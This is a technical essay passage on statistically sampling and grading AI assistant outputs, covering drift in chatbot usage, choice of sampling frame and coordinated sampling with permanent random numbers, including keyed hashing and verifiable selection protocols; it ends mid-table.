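Whole conversations are hard to assign to a single time window. One that started in March and continued in June belongs to two periods, and its length may have changed since the evaluator calculated its inclusion probability. Single outputs avoid both problems because each has one date and a fixed preceding context.

Whether evaluators sample conversations or outputs also affects the estimate. In their earlier work, OpenAI's researchers selected conversations at random and then one message from each. For the public data, they now sample uniformly over messages, and OpenAI notes that some reported shares differ as a result. The difference can be large when outputs in long conversations fail more often. Suppose 100,000 conversations have two outputs each, with 2% of those outputs failing, and 20,000 conversations have 40 outputs each, with 4.5% failing.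 Overall, 4% of the one million outputs fail. Choosing a conversation first and then one of its outputs gives an unweighted estimate of 2.4%, because an output in a short conversation is 20 times as likely to be sampled as one in a long conversation. Weighting corrects this if the evaluator recorded how many outputs each conversation contained at the time of the draw.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, divides a job into smaller calls to the model, which the company labels as distinct tasks in the March edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). If 10,000 of the assistant's coding answers became agent jobs with 30 logged outputs each, coding would grow from 1% of the frame to 23%, even though users wanted the same amount of work. The overall failure rate would move towards the rate for coding. An evaluator who wants the failure rate per job needs to list jobs as units and pay people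 to grade whole jobs.

### How fast chatbot use has changed

What people ask chatbots to do has changed substantially. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% between June 2024 and June 2025 (dates from Gizmodo). Personal use of Claude.ai grew from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%.

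Some changes in traffic are temporary. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, and its February figures come from a single week. Its Economic Index has since moved to continuous sampling. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The timing of weekends hardly matters for a 90-day window, but a 10-day window can contain two to four weekend days, a variation that sampling whole weeks avoids.

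To illustrate how much such changes would move a failure rate, assume that the assistant fails on 6% of personal requests and 3% of all others. The shift that Anthropic measured over three months would raise the overall rate from 4.05% to 4.26%, well within the sampling error of 1,500 outputs. If non-work requests stand in for personal ones, the year's change at ChatGPT would add 0.6 points. But broad categories may hide larger changes, and an evaluator who tracks a narrower subject, such as tax advice, would see much sharper swings.

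These figures also depend on what each study's frame includes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that its data exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. The figures updated in October still exclude Codex and enterprise use, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. When work moves to another product, the original product's failure rate can change even if its model stays the same.

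Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, conversations in which users express themselves, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. Chatterji and colleagues, whose study has the same title but covers a very different population, had found self-expression to be a relatively small part of ChatGPT use. An evaluator should therefore measure the drift in its own traffic before borrowing a figure from another service.

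### When a new model changes the questions

Some of the shift in use is a response to the models themselves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages involving multimedia rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of topics each participant raised grew steadily and increased markedly after GPT-4o's release. The timing suggests that the new model encouraged new uses, but people also branch out as they gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many distinct tasks and were sending 50% more messages a day.

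A better model can therefore have a higher overall failure rate. Suppose the old model failed on 2% of coding requests and 6% of medical ones, and users sent equal numbers of each. Its overall failure rate was 4%. The new model fails on 1.8% and 5.5%, but users now trust it with more medical requests, so these make up 80% of the total. Its overall rate is 4.8%, even though it is better at both kinds of request. With the old mix of requests, its rate would have been about 3.7%.

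The 4.8% correctly measures how often users currently receive a bad output, but it is misleading as a comparison of the two models. Reporting the failure rate for each kind of request alongside the total lets readers see both effects. This requires enough graded outputs of each kind, so evaluators may need to oversample rare but important subjects.

### How often prompts recur

If prompts recurred often, the evaluator could build a longer-lasting frame from them, but estimates of how often they recur vary widely. *SCALM* (2024), a paper on saving computation by reusing answers, examined two collections of chatbot conversations and found that answers to similar earlier queries could have been reused for 4.5% of queries in one and 7.5% in the other. WildChat looks much more repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* applied a filter for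 frequently repeated seven-word phrases, which left only 247,830 of WildChat's 1,016,665 English conversations.

The two results measure different things. Prompts made from one translation template share a phrase even when the texts to translate differ, so they can fail the phrase filter without having the same answer. The lower figures are more relevant to reusing answers, although they are from 2024 and may not hold for an assistant with different users.

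Individuals repeat themselves more. For *MeanCache* (2024), 20 regular ChatGPT users ran a script on their own computers that compared each person's queries with their earlier ones. On average, 31% of a participant's queries closely resembled one they had sent before. The participants were professors and graduate students, and the script skipped very long queries, so the figure may differ for other users or when such queries are included.

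An evaluator can measure how often prompts recur in its own log by adapting the procedure in *InstCache* (2024). *InstCache* converted prompts to lower case, stored 80% of them and counted how many of the other 20% exactly matched a stored prompt. For WildChat, it first removed repeats from the same IP address so that one busy user or program would not inflate the result. For sample coordination, the stored prompts should come from the old window and the test prompts from the new one, to show whether prompts return after the window moves.

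### Choosing a frame

A rolling window is usually the best choice for an evaluator who wants to know how the assistant is performing now. It keeps the target close to current traffic, and the evaluator can choose its length by weighing the cost of new labels against the delay in noticing a change. The labels still expire, and a model update partway through the window leaves the sample with outputs from two models.

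A frozen reference period avoids the expiry. If the evaluator always samples from January to March, the overlap ceiling stays at 1,500, barring deletions or design changes. This works for questions about the past, such as how many outputs from those months would fail a stricter rubric, although labels that the new rubric could change would need re-grading. A frozen period cannot measure the current failure rate. Running a new model on the frozen prompts produces new answers, which all need grading, and the prompts become less typical as use changes. For instance, a set frozen before April 2026 would contain too few image requests to represent ChatGPT today.

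The evaluator can also sample units that persist as traffic changes, such as users, and grade some of their outputs. In a two-stage design, for example, the evaluator selects 300 users and then five recent outputs from each. If 90% of users are still active after the window moves 90 days, up to 270 can stay in the sample.

All 1,500 outputs would still need new grades, since none of the old outputs is in the window. Keeping the same users mainly improves estimates of change, because differences between groups of users no longer add noise to the comparison. It also saves some work if graders need to learn about a user's project or company before judging an answer.

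Sampling several outputs per user makes the estimate for each period less precise. Outputs from the same user tend to resemble one another, so a user's fifth output adds less information than an output from someone new. The standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per user and ρ is the correlation between the grades of one user's outputs. With five outputs per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.4 times as large, so 1,500 graded outputs give the same precision as about 1,070 independent ones.

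Some people also use chatbots far more than others. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the median user had 60 conversations and the mean was 162. If an evaluator takes five outputs from each selected user, a light user's outputs are much more likely to be included than a heavy user's, so the evaluator has to weight them. An output's inclusion probability is the user's chance of selection multiplied by five and divided by the number of outputs that user had in the window.

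A fixed group of users also becomes less representative as new people join. Anthropic's newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Every draw must therefore give new users a chance of selection. The evaluator must also recognise returning users, which is difficult without accounts. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled IP address and a location, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats its results for individual WildChat users with caution.

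For an assistant that answers questions about a company's documents, the evaluator could instead sample documents and grade every answer that uses them. Graders who have already read a 50-page contract can check new answers about it more quickly. But answers that use no document would need a separate sample, and answers that use two documents would be more likely to be selected than answers that use one. If the evaluator selects each document independently with probability 0.01, the inclusion probability is 0.01 for an answer that uses one document and 0.0199 for an answer that uses two.

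A frame of recurring prompts suits services with many standard questions, such as customer support. The evaluator can keep a reference answer for each prompt and copy the old label when the assistant gives exactly the same answer in the same context. For a general assistant, this frame would miss most of the traffic, including many of the long and unusual requests that may be hardest to answer. The evaluator would still need to sample those requests from the rolling window.

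## Drawing overlapping samples with permanent random numbers

Once the evaluator has settled on a frame, coordinating two samples takes only one random number per output. The oldest method of this kind is Brewer, Early and Joyce's Poisson sampling with permanent random numbers. It has three steps:

1. Give each output i a random number uᵢ, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of every other output's number.
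2. Select the output if uᵢ is below its inclusion probability pᵢ.
3. Keep uᵢ. At the next draw, select the output if the same number is below its new inclusion probability qᵢ.

Each new output receives its own random number when it enters the log. The first sample must also be drawn with these numbers, so an evaluator who drew the graded set another way needs a different method.

### Why the rule works

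A uniform random number has a 30% chance of being below 0.3 and, in general, a chance pᵢ of being below pᵢ. Each output therefore enters the old sample with exactly the intended probability, pᵢ, and likewise enters the new sample with probability qᵢ.

An output is in both samples if its number is below both pᵢ and qᵢ, which means below the smaller of the two:

P(output i is in both samples) = P(uᵢ < min(pᵢ, qᵢ)) = min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

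Adding this up over all outputs gives the overlap ceiling, so no other method can have a larger expected overlap. Simulations in *Coordination of spatially balanced samples* match this result. One drew two samples, each with an expected size of 25, from 211 houses in Baltimore. Over 10,000 runs, the average overlap was 24.20 houses, equal to the ceiling, compared with 4.08 for independent draws.

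The proof assumes that an output's inclusion probability does not depend on its random number. The probability may depend on the output's topic, length or date, but not on whether someone has already graded it. Suppose the evaluator doubled the probability for the assistant's 1,500 graded outputs from 0.0015 to 0.003 and left the rest at 0.0015. All the graded outputs have numbers below 0.0015 and no other output does, so the new sample would be the same as the old one. But each output's weight would fall from 667 to 333, which would halve the estimated number of failures from 40,000 to 20,000.

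### An example with ten outputs

Suppose a log contains ten outputs, three of them medical. The old design gave every output a probability of 0.40. The new design raises this to 0.75 for medical outputs and lowers it to 0.25 for the others. The expected sample size is 4 in both cases.

| Output | Random number | Old probability | New probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (medical) | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Enters |
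| 2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Leaves |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Stays |
| 4 (medical) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Stays |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Never selected |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Never selected |
| 7 (medical) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Never selected |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Stays |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Never selected |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Leaves |

The old sample consists of outputs 2, 3, 4, 8 and 10, and the new one of outputs 1, 3, 4 and 8, so only output 1 needs a new label. The samples share 3 outputs, close to the maximum expected overlap of 3 × 0.40 + 7 × 0.25 = 2.95. Independent draws would share 1.6 outputs on average.

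A medical output in the old sample stays in the new one, because its selection probability has risen and its random number has not changed. The other outputs can be dropped but not added. The evaluator therefore replaces only as many outputs as the change in design requires.

### The sample size varies

The old sample in the example has five outputs, although the design called for four. The rule decides on each output separately, so the total varies by chance. Ohlsson (1998), in *Sequential Poisson Sampling*, notes that the variance of the sample size is about equal to the intended size. For the assistant's intended sample of 1,500, the standard deviation is about 39, so roughly one sample in 20 will have fewer than 1,424 or more than 1,576 outputs.

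A grading budget can probably cover a 5% overrun, but small groups are a bigger problem. If the evaluator wants five outputs in a rare language, the sample will contain none about 0.7% of the time, and it will often contain two or eight.

The varying sample size also makes the Horvitz-Thompson estimator less precise. If 96% of the assistant's outputs pass, a sample of 1,580 outputs will have about 1,517 passes. Giving each pass a weight of 667 produces an estimated pass rate of 101%. Over many samples, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for a fixed sample of 1,500. Dividing by the number of outputs drawn, instead of the number intended, removes nearly all of the excess error. When selection probabilities are unequal, the corresponding correction divides the weighted number of passes by the sum of the weights.

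The overlap varies for the same reason. In the Baltimore simulation, its standard deviation was 4.5 houses, compared with about 1.7 for two fixed-size methods. Those methods had lower average overlaps, at 21.5 and 22.2 houses.

### Taking the smallest numbers

If every output has the same inclusion probability, the evaluator can fix the sample size at n by taking the n outputs in the frame with the smallest random numbers. Every set of n outputs is equally likely to have the smallest numbers, so this is a simple random sample.

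If the frame stays the same and the evaluator later wants 2,000 outputs, the first 1,500 are the ones already graded, so the overlap always reaches its ceiling of 1,500. When the window has moved, the overlap falls slightly short of the ceiling. The cut-off between selected and unselected outputs depends on the random numbers of the outputs that entered and left, so it differs a little between the two draws. For the assistant's 30-day move, the expected overlap is about 992 instead of 1,000.

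### Sequential Poisson sampling

When probabilities differ, the ranking has to take them into account. Ohlsson's sequential Poisson sampling divides each random number by the output's inclusion probability and takes the n outputs with the smallest results:

ranking value = uᵢ / pᵢ

Ordinary Poisson sampling selects every output whose ranking value is below 1. The sequential version moves this cut-off up or down until exactly n outputs are below it. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same constant does not change the order of the outputs, so the evaluator can divide by any measure of size instead of the probability, such as the number of times users viewed an output.

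If each sample in the ten-output example has four places, the old sample loses output 10 and keeps outputs 2, 3, 4 and 8. The new sample consists of outputs 3, 4, 8 and 1, which have the smallest ranking values in the new draw (0.32, 0.36, 0.76 and 0.83). The two samples share outputs 3, 4 and 8, so the overlap is again 3.

The same method works when the assistant's sample design changes to give 600 places to medical outputs. The cut-off on the random number is then about 0.006 for medical outputs and 0.001 for the rest, so every medical output in the old sample stays and new medical outputs replace about a third of the others.

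Ohlsson points out that a ranked list also lets the sampler replace irrelevant units. The Swedish business register contained shops that were irrelevant to the price index, which the office discovered only after selecting them. It could skip such a shop, take the next one on the list, and still have a sequential Poisson sample of the relevant shops. An evaluator could likewise skip test messages from the company's own staff that only a grader can recognise. But skipping outputs because they are hard to grade would exclude part of the target population.

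### Pareto sampling

Rosén (2000), in *A User's Guide to Pareto πps Sampling*, recommends a different ranking value, which replaces both the number and the probability with their odds:

ranking value = [uᵢ / (1 − uᵢ)] ÷ [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

The evaluator again takes the n outputs with the smallest values. Pareto sampling is named after the Pareto distribution, whose shape the formula follows. In the ten-output example, it selects the same four outputs as sequential Poisson sampling, but in a different order.

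Rosén proved that, for large samples, Pareto sampling gives the most precise estimates of any method in this family, whatever the evaluator wants to measure. In his simulations it was slightly more precise when the quantity of interest was proportional to the size measure, and sometimes considerably more precise when it was not. The large gains occurred when the sample was a substantial part of the population. The assistant's sample is 0.15% of its log, so the choice of method makes almost no difference. When uᵢ and pᵢ are that small, 1 − uᵢ and 1 − pᵢ are both almost 1, and the Pareto formula is practically uᵢ / pᵢ.

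### How close the probabilities are to their targets

Sequential Poisson and Pareto sampling match the intended probabilities only approximately. Suppose an evaluator wants to select one of two outputs, the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Sequential Poisson sampling selects the first whenever u₁ is less than twice u₂, which happens 75% of the time instead of the intended 67%. Pareto sampling selects it about 72% of the time.

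The error shrinks quickly as samples grow. *On Inclusion Probabilities for Order Sampling* (Rosén, 1998) proves that the actual inclusion probabilities converge on the targets. It also calculates the actual probabilities for populations in which one unit differs in size from all the others. Pareto sampling came closest to the targets in these calculations, and its error was negligible once the sample and the unsampled remainder each had more than about five units.

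Ohlsson tested sequential Poisson sampling on data from the Swedish Consumer Price Index before it came into use for the index in 1989. The main population was 260 department stores, with size measured as the number of employees plus one. The aim was to estimate a price index for a pair of men's socks between December 1987 and December 1988. Only some stores had reported prices, so Ohlsson filled in the rest from the distribution of known price changes. He also used a smaller population of every tenth store, and another of 477 machinery manufacturers, for which he estimated investment.

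Each simulation drew between 1,500 and 7,020 pairs of samples. In every pair, a Poisson sample and a sequential Poisson sample used the same random numbers. The Poisson estimates in the table include the correction for the actual sample size.

| Population | Units | Intended sample size | True value | Average estimate, sequential Poisson | Standard deviation, sequential Poisson | Standard deviation, Poisson |
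|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department stores | 260 | 41 | 106.93 | 106.92 | 3.01 | 3.03 |
| Department stores | 260 | 5 | 106.93 | 107.02 | 9.27 | 14.26 |
| Every tenth store | 25 | 9 | 106.46 | 106.38 | 7.01 | 7.36 |
| Machinery manufacturers | 477 | 50 | 18.822 | 18.838 | 3.54 | 3.57 |

The estimates had almost no bias, even with five stores. Poisson sampling did much worse at that size because some samples were empty and counted as estimates of zero. Without the correction for sample size, the standard deviation for 41 stores would have been 14.94 instead of about 3.

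Ohlsson also counted how often each store entered the samples of 41. The smallest store's observed frequency matched its target of 0.031, and the largest store's was 0.754 against a target of 0.741. The largest error in any of the four simulations was for a unit that entered 96% of samples instead of the intended 91%. Because the largest errors affected units that were almost certain to be selected, Ohlsson suggests including a few such units automatically. An evaluator's sampling probabilities of 0.0015 or 0.006 are far below that range.

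A second study in 1994 used price changes for vegetables and furniture. It took samples of 10 to 22 price quotations from eight populations of 48 to 124. Sequential Poisson estimates varied slightly less than Poisson estimates in all eight populations, and the usual formula for estimating their variance worked well.

For evaluators who need exact inclusion probabilities, Aires, Jonasson and Nerman (2002) proved in *Order Sampling Design with Prescribed Inclusion Probabilities* that the inputs to the ranking formula can be adjusted so that the actual probabilities equal the targets. Sampford sampling, an older design, also gives exact probabilities but can be slow to produce a sample, according to Bondesson, Traat and Lundqvist (2006) in *Pareto Sampling versus Sampford and Conditional Poisson Sampling*. They show that its results are very close to those of Pareto sampling.

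A simpler remedy is to correct the weights. Computer scientists call sampling with the same ranking as sequential Poisson sampling "priority sampling", and *Coordinated Weighted Sampling* (Cohen, Kaplan and Sen, 2009) describes weights that make its estimates exactly unbiased. The evaluator records the ranking value c of the first output that missed the sample and replaces pᵢ with c × pᵢ, or with 1 if the product exceeds 1. In the ten-output example, output 7 was the first to miss the new sample, with a value of 1.11, so the corrected probability is 0.83 for the selected medical outputs and 0.28 for the others. The correction works because, with the other outputs' random numbers held fixed, a selected output would have stayed in the sample with any random number below c × pᵢ.

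### Which methods reach the ceiling

Besides simple random sampling, only two of the methods that Matei and Smith review reach the ceiling: Poisson sampling with permanent random numbers and Keyfitz's original procedure, which selects one unit at a time. Fixed-size samples with unequal probabilities generally fall short of it. If several other outputs have small ranking values, an output can be left out even though its random number is below its inclusion probability.

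The loss is usually small. The documentation of the R package samplyr gives an example with an artificial register of 6,823 firms. The example draws 200 firms with probabilities proportional to revenue and 150 with probabilities proportional to the number of employees, using sequential Poisson sampling with the same random numbers. The two samples share 132 firms, against a ceiling of 133. With new random numbers for the second sample, they share 33.

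*Coordination of Conditional Poisson Samples* (Grafström and Matei, 2015) presents two more fixed-size methods, one of which uses permanent random numbers. In simulations, both methods produced overlap close to that of Poisson sampling.

| Method | Selection rule | Sample size | Inclusion probabilities | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | uᵢ below pᵢ | Varies | Exact | Reaches the ceiling |
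| Smallest numbers | n smallest uᵢ | Fixed | Exact, but the same for every output | Reaches the ceiling if the frame is unchanged, otherwise very close |
| Sequential Poisson | n smallest uᵢ / pᵢ | Fixed | Approximate | Usually close to the ceiling |
| Pareto | n smallest ratios of odds | Fixed | Approximate, usually closer than sequential Poisson | Usually close to the ceiling |

For a uniform sample of the assistant's outputs, the natural choice is to take those with the smallest permanent random numbers. If the evaluator wants some outputs to be more likely to be selected, either sequential Poisson or Pareto sampling will work.

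### Computing the number from an identifier

A statistical office stores each firm's random number in its register. An evaluator with millions of outputs can avoid storing the numbers by computing them from identifiers that the log already contains. A keyed hash function turns an identifier and a secret key into a string of bits that looks random. The same identifier and key always produce the same bits. With the standard function HMAC-SHA256, the calculation is

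uᵢ = (first 64 bits of HMAC-SHA256(key, identifierᵢ), read as a whole number) / 2⁶⁴

Suppose the result for one output, written in hexadecimal, begins with 0031b5. The output's random number is then about 0.00076, which is below 0.0015, so Poisson sampling would select it. Any computer with the key can repeat the calculation months later and get the same answer.

The identifier must stay the same while the output is in the log. If a database migration assigned new identifiers, all the random numbers would change and the next sample would overlap with the old one only by chance. The identifier must also be unique. Hashing the answer's text instead would give identical answers the same random number. If the assistant had written the same refusal 10,000 times, a Poisson sample would contain all 10,000 copies with probability 0.0015 and otherwise none, whereas the evaluator expects about 15.

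### Why the key must be secret

If the hash had no secret key, anyone who could see an output's identifier could work out whether graders were likely to read it. Many systems assign the identifier before the model answers, so a developer under pressure to improve the failure rate could send the requests with small random numbers to a stronger model. The sample would still have the right inclusion probabilities, but the graded answers would be better than the rest, and no weighting could correct for this. Someone could also keep generating identifiers for a bad answer until it received a large number.

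Permanent random numbers make secrecy more important, since one leak reveals the likely selections for every later draw. Replacing the key after a leak restores secrecy but loses the overlap with the existing sample. The people who run the assistant should therefore not have the key.

### The same idea in computer science

Computer scientists also use hashing to coordinate samples. Cohen, Kaplan and Sen apply the same hash function to data from different places or periods, so each computer can draw its own sample without seeing the other data. For the estimators that Cohen and Kaplan study, the hash values only have to be uniform and pairwise independent, so knowing one item's hash value reveals nothing about any other single item's.

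Engineers apply the same rule when they monitor software. A trace records one request as it passes through the parts of a system, and keeping every trace is expensive. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring data. Its *TraceState* specification, still in development, compares a 56-bit random value with a threshold that depends on the sampling probability. The value can come from the trace's identifier, and OpenTelemetry is adopting a draft web standard that requires the identifier's last 56 bits to be random. All parts of the system use the same value, so a part that keeps 10% of traces also keeps every trace that another part keeps at 1%. Each retained record has a weight of one divided by its sampling probability, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

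Using these bits as permanent random numbers is risky because they are not secret and may already have determined which records are in the log. OpenTelemetry keeps traces whose values are at or above the threshold. If it kept 10% of traces, all of them would have numbers of at least 0.9, and an evaluator who selected outputs with numbers below 0.0015 would get an empty sample. The evaluator can avoid these problems by computing a separate number with their own key.

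### Letting outsiders verify the selection

A secret key protects the evaluation from the people who run the assistant, but outsiders still have to trust the evaluator. An evaluator who tried 20 keys and kept the sample with the fewest failures would report a failure rate of about 3.1% on average when the true rate was 4%.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a protocol called NoCherry to prevent this. It works as follows:

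1. The data holder computes a hash of every item, mixed with a secret random string so that nobody can guess the content, and signs the complete list.
2. It registers the list with several independent servers, which record the time.
3. A public randomness beacon, a network that publishes a new random value every three seconds, determines the selection. The protocol uses a value that does not yet exist when the servers accept the list.
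4. For each item, the protocol computes HMAC-SHA256 with the beacon value as the key and hashes of the list and the item as the input. It selects the item if the first 64 bits are below a threshold. Another mode uses the same ingredients to shuffle the list and select a fixed number of items.
5. The data holder reveals the selected items, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check them.

The data holder must register the list before the beacon value is known, because otherwise it could adjust the list until the selection looked good. It could also register several versions of the list and publish only the best result. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 35% chance of missing all of them. With five secret attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses them all rises to 88%. The protocol therefore lets the holder register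 only one list under a name agreed in advance. Auditors check which list the servers have, so the holder cannot secretly discard an unfavourable draw.

The protocol needs little computing time or storage. For 100,000 items, preparing the list took 200 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking a server's receipt took 119 or 239 milliseconds, depending on the mode. The list takes up about 67 bytes per item, or 67 megabytes for the assistant's million outputs. Karamuk and colleagues tested the servers only on a local network, and the current version had not yet been used in production. The protocol does not cover items that the holder leaves off the list, so a company could remove its worst outputs before registering the rest and still pass every check.

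NoCherry's random numbers depend on the list and the beacon value, which both change at each draw, so two successive samples would overlap only by chance. An evaluator could probably combine NoCherry with permanent random numbers by registering each day's outputs separately. The first beacon value after registration would give that day's outputs their random numbers, which the evaluator would keep for all later draws. The outputs would be fixed before anyone knew their numbers, and outsiders could verify every sample. This combination appears untested.

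An easier precaution is for the evaluator to publish a hash of the secret key before the first output of the window exists, and later show the key to an auditor. The evaluator then cannot switch keys after seeing the grades. Someone who has the key could still manipulate the identifiers.

### Software

Two R packages include these methods. Gylling's *Permanent Random Number Sampling* documents version 1.1.0 of prnsamplr, which can select the units with the smallest random numbers or draw a Pareto sample, either from the whole frame or separately within groups. The user supplies the random numbers as a column of the data. samplyr also accepts permanent random numbers and offers Poisson, sequential Poisson and Pareto sampling. When all probabilities are equal, sequential Poisson sampling is the same as selecting the units with the smallest numbers, so samplyr can do that too.

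Neither package is essential. Rosén's guide includes a three-line program for Pareto sampling, and a database query can do the same by computing the ranking value, sorting by it and returning the first 1,500 rows. The query should also save each selected output's inclusion probability and the ranking value of row 1,501, which the evaluator needs for the corrected weights.

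## Maximising overlap with a set that has already been graded

An evaluator who wants to reuse graded outputs probably drew them with an ordinary random-sampling command and didn't save the random numbers. The evaluator can still coordinate a new sample with the first if they know each output's inclusion probability in the first draw. The simplest method is to assign the outputs permanent random numbers now, choosing numbers that could have produced the first sample.

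### Assigning random numbers afterwards

Under Poisson sampling with permanent random numbers, every selected output has a number below its inclusion probability pᵢ, and every other output has a number above it. The evaluator can therefore work backwards from the first sample:

- An output in the first sample gets a random number spread evenly between 0 and pᵢ.
- Any other output in the old frame gets a random number spread evenly between pᵢ and 1.

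The new draw then follows the usual rule and selects an output if its number is below the new probability qᵢ.

In the ten-output log from the previous section, every output first had a probability of 0.40. The new design raises this to 0.75 for medical outputs and lowers it to 0.25 for the others. A graded medical output has a number below 0.40, so it is certain to stay. A graded output on another subject stays only if its number is below 0.25, which has a probability of 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. An ungraded medical output has a number between 0.40 and 1 and enters if that number is below 0.75, a chance of 0.35/0.60, or about 58%. The remaining outputs cannot enter. In general,

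P(a graded output stays) = min(qᵢ / pᵢ, 1)

P(an ungraded output enters) = max((qᵢ − pᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ), 0)

Ernst describes a procedure published by Pollock in 1984 that applies these two probabilities directly, without random numbers, and reaches the overlap ceiling. For the assistant's change of design, which gives 600 of the 1,500 places to medical outputs, the procedure keeps all of the roughly 150 graded medical outputs and two thirds of the 1,350 other graded outputs, then adds about 450 ungraded medical outputs.

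Random numbers are more useful than Pollock's procedure if the evaluator expects further rounds, because the same numbers coordinate every later sample. The evaluator should assign them once and keep them. If the evaluator instead worked backwards from the first sample in each round, the outputs added since that sample would get new numbers, and some of those outputs would leave the sample for no reason.

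Here too, the evaluator can compute the permanent random numbers with a keyed hash instead of storing them. If vᵢ is the number between 0 and 1 that the hash produces for output i, the permanent random number is pᵢ × vᵢ for an output in the first sample and pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × vᵢ for any other output. The evaluator then only has to keep the key, the first-round probabilities and a list of the 1,500 selected identifiers. The key must not have been used in the first draw.

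### When the repair is exact

Before the first draw, output i had a chance pᵢ of receiving a number between 0 and pᵢ, and a chance 1 − pᵢ of receiving one between pᵢ and 1. The number is uniform within each range, so over both steps it is uniform between 0 and 1. Its chance of being below qᵢ is therefore qᵢ. This argument holds for any first design, provided pᵢ is correct.

The numbers assigned to different outputs are independent only if the first draw selected or rejected each output separately, as in Poisson sampling. Otherwise, the dependence between outputs carries over into the new sample. Suppose the evaluator first selected 30 conversations at random and graded all 50 outputs in each. All 1,500 graded outputs then have low numbers, and a new draw with unchanged probabilities would select the same 30 conversations. Each output still has the right chance of selection, but a formula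 that treats the 1,500 selections as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Dependence also matters for methods that rank the numbers, such as sequential Poisson sampling, because whether an output is selected depends on the other outputs' numbers. For these methods, the rule above is only approximate if the first sample had a fixed size.

If the graded outputs are a uniform sample of fixed size, the evaluator can reconstruct suitable random numbers exactly. The evaluator draws and sorts one million random numbers, then assigns the 1,500 smallest to the graded outputs and the rest to the other outputs, in random order within each group. These numbers have the same distribution as if the first draw had used them, because when a draw takes the smallest numbers, every set of 1,500 outputs is equally likely to hold them, whatever the sorted values are. Any of the methods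 in the previous section will therefore work.

### Keyfitz's procedure

Keyfitz's procedure needs no permanent random numbers, but it applies only to samples of one unit, usually one from each of many groups, or strata. Suppose a customer-support assistant reuses a set of standard answers. The evaluator groups these answers by topic and picks one from each group to grade, with probability proportional to how often the assistant gives it. In one group, the shares of answers A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the first draw and are now 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

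The procedure has three rules:

1. If the selected answer's probability has risen or stayed the same, keep it.
2. If its probability has fallen, keep it with probability q/p.
3. If it is dropped, choose a replacement among the answers whose probabilities have risen, in proportion to the increases.

If the evaluator graded B or C last time, that answer stays. If the evaluator graded A, it stays with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and otherwise C replaces it, because only C's probability has risen. The new inclusion probabilities come out as intended:

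- A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- B: 0.3
- C: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

The evaluator keeps the same answer with probability 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. This is the overlap ceiling, so no procedure can do better. Two independent draws would give the same answer with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35.

Sunter extended this idea to larger samples by treating each possible sample as a single unit. As Matei and Smith explain, the procedure keeps the whole old sample with a probability of 1 or the ratio of its new probability to its old one, whichever is smaller. If it rejects the old sample, it draws candidates from the new design until it accepts one. Ernst points out that this can produce less overlap than is possible, because the procedure does not favour replacements that share some units with the old sample.

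### Exponential sampling

Ohlsson's exponential sampling also selects one unit from each stratum, but it uses permanent random numbers and can therefore coordinate any number of samples. It selects the unit with the smallest ranking value:

ranking value = −log(1 − uᵢ) / pᵢ

The numerator, written Eᵢ, has an exponential distribution, the standard model for the waiting time until a random event. Dividing it by pᵢ gives a waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. The chance that unit i's event comes first is its share of the total rate, which is pᵢ because the rates add up to 1.

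The overlap follows from the same property. Unit i wins both draws if every other unit j has a larger ranking value both times, which means that Eⱼ is greater than Eᵢ multiplied by the larger of pⱼ/pᵢ and qⱼ/qᵢ. The chance that Eⱼ exceeds m × t is e^(−mt). Multiplying these chances together and averaging over the possible values of Eᵢ gives

P(unit i is selected both times) = 1 / (1 + sum, over the other units j, of max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ))

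For answer A, the larger ratio is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for both B and C, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 0.40. For B, the larger ratios are 5/3 and 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 5/3 + 1), or about 0.273. For C, they are 2.5 and 1.5, so the probability is 1/(1 + 2.5 + 1.5) = 0.20.

| Answer | Old probability | New probability | Selected twice, independent draws | Selected twice, Keyfitz | Selected twice, exponential sampling |
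|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
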